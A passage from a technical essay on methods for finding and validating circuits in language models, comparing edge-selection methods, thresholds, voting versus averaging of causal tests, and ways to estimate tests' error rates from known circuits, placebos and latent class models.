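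The greedy search looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a strong edge that lies behind a weak one. Nikankin and colleagues replaced it with integer programming, which searches for the best circuit as a whole:

maximise the sum of score(e) × x(e) over all edges e

Here x(e) is 1 if edge e is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. The circuit may have at most k edges, and every component in it except the input and output needs at least one incoming and one outgoing edge.

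They tried two further changes. The bootstrap filter drops edges whose scores have uncertain signs. The other change sets a minimum share of positive edges. CMD ranks edges by absolute score, which can fill a circuit with edges that work against the right answer. They therefore fill a fixed share of the circuit with the highest-scoring positive edges, then choose the rest by absolute score.

The table compares these changes with the greedy search on validation data, across six combinations of model and task. Lower CMD and higher CPR are better.

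| Selection method | Average CMD | Combinations with better CMD | Average CPR | Combinations with better CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.071 | – | 2.60 | – |
| Integer programming | 0.072 | 3 of 6 | 2.60 | 2 of 6 |
| Positive share | 0.069 | 3 of 6 | not tested | – |
| Bootstrap filter | 0.147 | 2 of 6 | 2.76 | 6 of 6 |
| Integer programming and positive share | 0.068 | 4 of 6 | not tested | – |
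| Integer programming and bootstrap filter | 0.146 | 2 of 6 | 2.75 | 5 of 6 |
| Bootstrap filter and positive share | 0.081 | 2 of 6 | not tested | – |
| All three | 0.130 | 2 of 6 | not tested | – |

In early experiments, integer programming found circuits with significantly higher total scores, but these circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores differ from the edges' true importance. Adding up the scores is also questionable, because both inputs of an OR gate can score zero even though the circuit needs one of them, and a better optimiser will leave out both more reliably.

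On the public test data, integer programming with a positive share improved CMD in four of the six combinations, by less than 0.003 each time, but the average across all six got slightly worse. Requiring at least 90% positive edges gave the same CMD as no requirement in all six combinations, while requiring at least 30% changed it in five. Any circuit that meets the 90% requirement also meets the 30% one, so either the solver did not always find the best circuit or the code differs from the published formula.

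### One global threshold

All of these methods need a circuit size in advance. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, proposes a single threshold for the whole model that selects edges by their marginal contribution. According to its abstract, a second threshold, based on a null hypothesis, controls the family-wise error, the chance of including even one edge by mistake.

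The significance threshold can exclude edges that look important by chance, and the other threshold would have to exclude edges whose effects are real but trivial.

According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, the researcher chooses how much of the behaviour to keep, such as 95%, and the method sets its main threshold by searching for the smallest circuit that keeps that much. The method then adds some edges from just below that threshold, because noise could have put them on either side, and repairs broken paths. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the search tried about 15 circuits and chose one with about 750 edges. The summary doesn't mention any control of family-wise error.

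A target of 95% is a choice, just as a target of 750 edges is, but it is easier to defend and to apply to another model. The search repeatedly halves the range of possible thresholds, which finds the smallest adequate circuit only if larger circuits always do better. They did not in the figures that Papernotes gives for IOI, where the circuit's extra prediction loss compared with the full model was 2.72 with 75 edges, 0.76 with 750 and 1.14 with 1,500.

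Papernotes reports that moving the target from 90% to 99% changed CPR by only 0.012. This is weak evidence that the choice of target is harmless, because CPR is designed to average over circuit sizes.

### What falls below the cut

Researchers usually set the cutoff by the circuit's average performance, so it tends to exclude components that matter only on unusual prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured one consequence by checking whether circuits give the same answer as the full model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong.

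On IOI, with mean ablation, the 26-head circuit and circuits from three search methods agreed with GPT-2 small on 97% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. When the model wrongly repeats the subject's name, the circuit usually gives the correct name.

Some of this is expected, because wrong answers are often close calls that any small change can reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. The gap shrank on several multiple-choice tasks but remained for every IOI circuit.

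They then restored parts of the model that the 26-head circuit leaves out, using a search that added 63 combinations of a head and a position in the text. On new prompts, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Adding random heads or biasing the output did not work as well.

An ordinary cutoff on average effect would miss these heads. The new test set had 26,000 prompts, and the model made errors on 225 of them, less than 1%. A head that shifted the logit difference by 1 on those 225 prompts and did nothing elsewhere would have an average effect of 0.009, or about 0.2% of the logit difference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured for the full model. A researcher studying why the model succeeds can safely leave this head out of the circuit, but one studying its mistakes needs to include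 it. Both could use the same graded scores, computed separately for the two kinds of prompt.

### Many circuits, one mechanism

A cutoff also makes circuits look more different than they are. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by changing the words in a task without changing the task. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and from a mixture of all four.

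They ran ACDC three times in each of these five conditions, with new words and prompts each time. They did this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. They chose one threshold for each model on the mixture, so differences between bands could not come from separate tuning.

In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 36.6% of the edges that appeared in either, while two circuits from the same band shared 38.5%. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently. Across the five models, the difference between the two kinds of pair was 1 to 3 percentage points.

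Edges found in only one band improved accuracy nearly as much on other bands. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added these edges to those common to all five conditions, the gain in accuracy on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the band where ACDC found them. Only 1% to 2% of these edges turned up in all three runs for their band.

Most of the band-specific edges were close to the cutoff. When the researchers ranked all edges by integrated gradients and kept the same number as ACDC, between 59% and 84% of the band-specific edges fell outside the selected set. The edges common to all conditions ranked well above the cutoff. ACDC had to keep some of many nearly interchangeable edges, and small differences in the prompts determined which ones it kept.

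Choosing at random among equally important edges can lower the overlap between two runs. Suppose 60 edges are clearly important and another 80 are equally good candidates for the 40 remaining places in a circuit of 100. Two runs that fill those places at random will share 80 edges on average, out of 120 that appear in either. That is an overlap of 67%, even if every edge has the same importance in both runs.

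Requiring edges to appear in all five conditions removed connections that the behaviour needs, because ACDC had kept different substitutes for them in different runs. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges found in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest, where the estimate was too unstable to use.

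A method that never finds real differences would produce similar results, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a test case with a known difference. They trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised word after another. Ablation confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for different rules shared 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

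The main experiment covers one family of models and two tasks, since a smaller version on subject–verb agreement gave broadly similar results. ACDC also kept or removed each edge at all text positions together, so it could have missed bands that use the same edge at different positions. Within those limits, low overlap between two binary circuits is poor evidence of two mechanisms. A better check is to run each circuit on the other's prompts.

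### Cutting before or after combining

When a researcher has several tests of the same property, it matters whether they apply a threshold to each measurement and then combine the results, as in a vote, or combine the measurements first and apply a single threshold.

In one version of the standard example, each test gives a z-score that averages 2.12 for causal heads and 0 for other heads, and the pass mark is 1.28.

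| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Passes | Average score | Probability of causal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.33 |
| Second head | 1.3 | 1.3 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.02 |

A 2-of-3 vote accepts the second head and rejects the first, although the first is far more likely to be causal.

If the researcher instead averages the scores and accepts any head with an average above 1.10, this rule accepts as many non-causal heads as the vote does, but it accepts the first head and rejects the second. The next table pairs each voting rule with a cutoff on the average that accepts the same number of non-causal heads.

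| Rule | Other heads accepted (of 120) | Causal heads accepted by voting (of 24) | Causal heads accepted by one cut on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 0.1 | 12.3 | 17.3 |
| 2-of-3 | 3.4 | 21.5 | 23.1 |
| 1-of-3 | 32.5 | 23.8 | 24.0 |

Applying a cutoff to each test score before combining them hurts the unanimous rule most. Averaging the three scores and then applying a high cutoff (1.78 here) protects against false acceptances as well as requiring three passes does, and it finds five more causal heads.

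This advantage depends on the measurements being trustworthy and on a common scale. A head with scores of 6, 0 and 0 averages 2.0, so it would pass even the strictest of these cuts but fail a 2-of-3 vote. If the 6 comes from a damaging baseline, the head should fail. The median is a useful compromise because, when all tests share one pass mark, a 2-of-3 vote accepts exactly those heads whose median score is above it. Reporting the first head's median of 1.2 keeps the vote's protection against a single misleading score and also shows how close the head came to passing.

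Tests of different properties need separate thresholds. To claim that a head is both necessary and sufficient, a researcher should first combine the repeated tests of each property into one score, then apply one threshold to each score and require the head to pass both.

ACDC reports only whether each edge is in the circuit, so a researcher who runs it several times has to combine the results by voting. Researchers can average attribution scores over runs before applying a threshold, and publishing the scores with the circuit lets others choose a different threshold.

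## Where the error rates of the tests come from

Bayes' rule, weighted scores and the choice of k in a vote all require each test's sensitivity and false positive rate. The standard example assumes values for these rates. To estimate them, a researcher has to either run the tests on components whose roles are already known or infer the rates from how often the tests agree.

### Models with known circuits

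One way to know a model's circuit is to build the model to implement a chosen circuit. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer. The compiler traces the program as a graph of operations, lists the values each variable can take, and turns each operation into an attention head or an MLP block. It then assigns these parts to layers, gives each variable its own space in the residual stream, and writes out the weights.

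Compiled models don't look much like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and most of the models lack the interactions that make noising and denoising give different results. Lindner and colleagues say that passing a test on such models should count as a minimum requirement. They tried to make a sorting model more realistic by compressing it into fewer dimensions. It still sorted almost perfectly, but it stored positions in a different form, so the original program was no longer an exact description of it.

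Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 of them from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of IOI. The training has three goals:

- The model gives the right answer.
- If a circuit component gets its value from another input, the output changes as the known circuit predicts.
- If a component outside the circuit gets its value from another input, the output stays the same.

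In one comparison, the weights of such a model had nearly the same distribution as those of an ordinarily trained one. When Gupta and colleagues pruned models with ACDC at various thresholds, the accuracy of these models correlated more strongly with that of ordinary models (0.80) than the accuracy of compiled models did (0.57).

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran three methods on 16 of these models in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. Their own method, CircuitLasso, fits a sparse regression to the activations without interventions. Precision is the share of selected edges that belong to the circuit, and recall is the same as sensitivity.

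| Method | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| CircuitLasso | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Results vary widely between the models in these averages. In each of the nine models with a two-edge circuit, the integrated-gradient method found one of the two edges and selected no wrong ones. In a model that detects trends in a list of numbers, it found none of the three edges. An estimate of 0.49 for the method's sensitivity would therefore be wrong for many of these models, and could be further off for GPT-2 small. Yin and colleagues also report a "false-positive rate" of 0.54 for this method, but that is the average number of wrong edges per model, not the share of irrelevant edges that pass.

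How the models were trained also affects the scores. Gupta and colleagues found that basic attribution patching did poorly and that the models had very small gradients, possibly because they had been trained to perfect scores. They also trained 69 of the models against backup behaviour by intervening on several outside components at once. Backup heads cause much of the disagreement between tests on IOI, so a test may look more sensitive on these models than it would be on GPT-2.

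The labels are also biased towards some tests. Training enforced the circuits with the same intervention that resample ablation uses, so resampling separates the components inside a circuit from those outside it almost perfectly. Zero ablation separates them less well, and in one model, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. The benchmark can't be used to tell whether this is a fault of zero ablation, because it was built with resampling.

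*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* has a similar problem. For one InterpBench model, the paper compared the known circuit with altered versions of the same size. The faithfulness score ranked the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well above the other in 1% of pairs under resample ablation, 0% under mean ablation and 72% under zero ablation. But the paper also used resampling to decide which circuit reproduced the answers better.

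Bayat Makou and colleagues mention a wider concern that results on synthetic models may not transfer to trained ones. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues gives some support for this concern. Exact patching of single edges had the best CMD of any method on IOI in GPT-2, but on a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, its AUROC was below that of random scores. The two metrics differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but it is unclear which one a researcher should use to predict the test's error rates on a third model.

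### Labels from circuits studied by hand

Researchers can avoid the problem of transfer by scoring tests on a trained model, using a circuit that others have worked out by hand as the source of labels, though these labels are less certain. Gupta and colleagues replaced the output of each attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small with its value from another IOI prompt. Replacing the median component in the published circuit changed the answer on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 0.8% for the median component outside it. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

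This comparison leaves out the first MLP block because its label is unclear. Replacing the block's output changed the answer on 99.9% of prompts, but Wang and colleagues had not studied it, so it isn't in the published circuit. If a test correctly detected the block, the detection would be counted as a false positive.

Errors in the labels distort the measured rates, and the direction of the distortion depends on how the researchers made the labels. Suppose the labels for the 144 heads in the standard example came from an earlier test with sensitivity 0.8 and false positive rate 0.1, and a researcher uses them to score a new test with the same true rates.

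| New test shares its result with the labels | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| For half of the heads | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Always | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Medical researchers know the first case well. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* warns that a new test can look less accurate than it is if researchers ignore the errors of the reference standard. In interpretability, the last two cases are at least as likely, because researchers usually find circuits by ablation and patching and then use those circuits to score other forms of ablation and patching. Zhang and Nanda's sensitivity of 0.46 on IOI could therefore be too low or too high.

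### Placebo components

To measure just the false positive rate, a researcher needs only components that have no role, which serve as placebos. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains that finding an effect where none should exist casts doubt on the same effect elsewhere. Long's placebo circuits and Shi and colleagues' randomly added edges are examples of such placebos.

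If 10 of 100 placebos pass a test, the estimated false positive rate is 0.10, with a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.18. With 40 passes out of 400, the interval narrows to 0.07 to 0.13.

Randomly chosen heads make poor placebos because some of them are causal. In the standard example, a random head passes a test with probability

1/6 × 0.8 + 5/6 × 0.1 = 0.22

which is more than twice the true false positive rate. Random edges work better, since few edges matter. If 1% are causal, a random edge passes with probability 0.107. Artificial placebos avoid this problem but may be too easy to reject, because a real head that does nothing for IOI may still do a lot for the model in general.

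Placebos can't reveal a test's sensitivity. Suppose a researcher knows that the false positive rate is 0.1 and sees 22% of all heads pass. A base rate of one in six and a sensitivity of 0.8 would explain this, but so would a base rate of one in four and a sensitivity of 0.57. The researcher can conclude only that at least 13% of the heads are causal, because with fewer causal heads, even a perfectly sensitive test would pass less than 22% of all heads.

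### Estimating the rates from agreement between tests

Epidemiologists often have to evaluate tests for a disease without knowing for certain who has it. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 how to estimate the error rates from the pattern of results alone, using what statisticians now call a latent class model. The latent class is the unknown true status, here whether a head is causal. If the tests are independent once that status is known, the probability that a head passes two of them, written out for disease tests in *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, is

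P(both pass) = base rate × sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate₁ × false positive rate₂

Every other combination of passes and fails has a similar equation. The researcher looks for the rates that best reproduce the observed shares, which requires at least as many independent shares as unknowns.

With R tests and S groups of heads, there are 2R error rates and S base rates to estimate. Each group has 2^R possible combinations of results, and their shares must add up to 1, so the group supplies 2^R − 1 independent numbers.

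| Tests | Groups | Unknowns | Independent numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 15 |

Requiring the last column to be at least as large as the one before it gives the condition that *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* attributes to Hui and Walter:

S ≥ R / (2^(R−1) − 1)

Three tests need only one group of components, while two tests need two groups with different base rates, such as early and late layers. The two-group design also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups, which is doubtful for layers that do different things.

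With three informative tests, there are exactly two solutions for the error rates. One is the true set of rates, and the other swaps the causal and non-causal labels. The assumption that each test passes causal heads more often than non-causal ones rules out the second solution.

A unique solution is of little use if the data can't estimate it precisely. If all the tests have the same sensitivity and false positive rate, two tests give the same average results in the standard example as in a case where a quarter of the heads are causal, the sensitivity is 0.67 and the false positive rate is 0.07. A third test can distinguish the two cases, because an average of 12.4 heads would pass all three tests in the standard example and 10.8 in the alternative. But chance typically shifts that count by two or three heads, so data from one model with 144 heads would rarely show which case is right.

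Medical studies can use far larger samples. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculates that a study of a tuberculosis test in two groups of cattle needs about 50,000 samples to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 percentage points. A more common condition would require fewer samples, but a graph with tens of thousands of edges is still a better candidate for this method than a set of attention heads.

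### From human annotators to causal tests

Dawid and Skene reached nearly the same model in 1979 by a different route. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes their problem as recovering patients' true responses from recorded answers. People who label data now use the method to combine annotators of unknown reliability. For causal tests it would work like this:

1. Guess each head's status, for instance by majority vote.
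2. Estimate the base rate and each test's error rates as if the guesses were right.
3. Use Bayes' rule with these rates to give each head a probability of being causal.
4. Re-estimate the rates, counting each head in proportion to its probability, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

With the average results of the standard example, the first round gives a sensitivity of 0.83, a false positive rate of 0.09 and a base rate of 0.17, all close to the true values. Later rounds remove the remaining error. With real data, the procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best one, so it is worth running from several starting guesses.

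The annotators don't have to be human. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) uses the method to combine several models that detect seizures in newborns. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for language models that label text, and says it outperforms majority voting when annotators make different kinds of errors. Causal tests do make different kinds of errors, but the method also assumes that their errors are independent.

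### What dependence does to the estimates

Suppose, as in the earlier example of shared errors, that three tests return a single shared result for half of the heads. A latent class model that assumes independence would then estimate:

| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Base rate | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Probability that a head with three passes is causal | 0.72 | over 0.99 |

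The model estimates higher accuracy for tests that agree with each other, so tests that make the same mistakes look better than they are. The fit would not warn the researcher of this, because the model estimates seven unknowns from seven numbers and so reproduces the average results exactly. A fourth test would leave six spare numbers for checking the fit.

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* says that tests are commonly dependent because they measure the same biological marker or because they are all more sensitive to severe cases. Causal tests can be dependent for similar reasons. They often share a baseline, and heads with large effects tend to pass every test while heads with small effects tend to fail every test. Even tests with different baselines and prompts would therefore be dependent if the researcher treated all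 causal heads as one class.

In 2001 Dendukuri and Joseph proposed adding dependence terms to the model. Each pair of dependent tests needs two terms, one for each true status. Three tests with three dependent pairs then have 13 unknowns but still only seven numbers, so the researcher has to supply the rest as prior information. More tests help if most pairs are independent. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* analyses four tests for an infection of sheep and goats, two of which detect antibodies. It allows for dependence within that pair and within the other pair, but not between the two pairs, so it has 13 unknowns and 15 numbers.

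A researcher could group causal tests by baseline in the same way, but would have to know the groups beforehand. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* cautions that latent class estimates always depend to some extent on the statistical model used. A latent class is also defined only by what the tests tend to agree on. If all the tests use a damaging baseline, the class may consist of the heads whose removal damages the network most, whether or not those heads have anything to do with names.

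### Which verdicts survive a wrong guess

When nobody can measure the rates well, a researcher can recompute the verdicts with other plausible values. In the standard example, a head with two passes and one fail has a 0.74 probability of being causal. If the false positive rate is really 0.2, a pass multiplies the odds by only 4 and a fail by 0.25:

posterior odds = 1/5 × 4 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.8

probability = 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.44

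| Tests passed | Original rates | False positive rate 0.2 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

If both kinds of error are equally bad, only the verdict on heads with two passes and one fail changes, once the false positive rate exceeds about 0.18. The sensitivity hardly matters for these heads, because a less sensitive test weakens both the passes as evidence for a causal role and the fail as evidence against one. For any sensitivity between 0.4 and 0.9, the probability that these heads have a causal role stays between 0.64 and 0.77.

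Fortunately, the false positive rate is the one that placebos can measure. With 100 placebos, the interval reaches 0.18, so 100 is barely enough to support accepting these heads, while 400 would be plenty.

The table assumes independent tests, so it overstates the probability for heads with three passes. If the tests share half their results and the false positive rate is 0.2, the probability falls to 0.56. A researcher who accepts anything above 0.5 would still include such a head, but one who requires 0.9 would not.

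### Are simple votes safer?

Taking a vote among the tests still involves a guess about their error rates, because the best choice of k, the number of tests that must pass, depends on those rates. For example, 2-of-3 is the best rule when the false positive rate is 0.1, but the unanimous rule is best when it is 0.2. Dawes' results with equal weights do give some support to voting when the rates are guesses.

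| Rule | Wrong verdicts if the rate is 0.1 | Wrong verdicts if the rate is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 5.9 | 15.0 |
| 3-of-3 | 11.8 | 12.7 |

A researcher who thinks the two rates are equally likely should choose the 2-of-3 rule, which makes 10.4 errors on average, compared with 12.3 for the unanimous rule. The unanimous rule is safer only in that its number of errors varies less.

A researcher who gives the tests equal votes is also guessing how they compare. The next table gives the number of wrong verdicts when the researcher counts one test double and requires three points. The first row uses the standard example, and the second uses the earlier tests A, B and C, of which A is the best and C the worst.

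| True quality of the tests | Equal votes | A counts double | C counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5.9 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| A best, C worst | 13.5 | 7.6 | 18.7 |

Giving the best test a double vote prevents about six errors, while giving it to the worst test adds about five. If all the tests are equally good, favouring any one of them adds two. Equal votes are therefore the better choice when it isn't known which test is best, but placebos can provide part of the evidence for favouring one.
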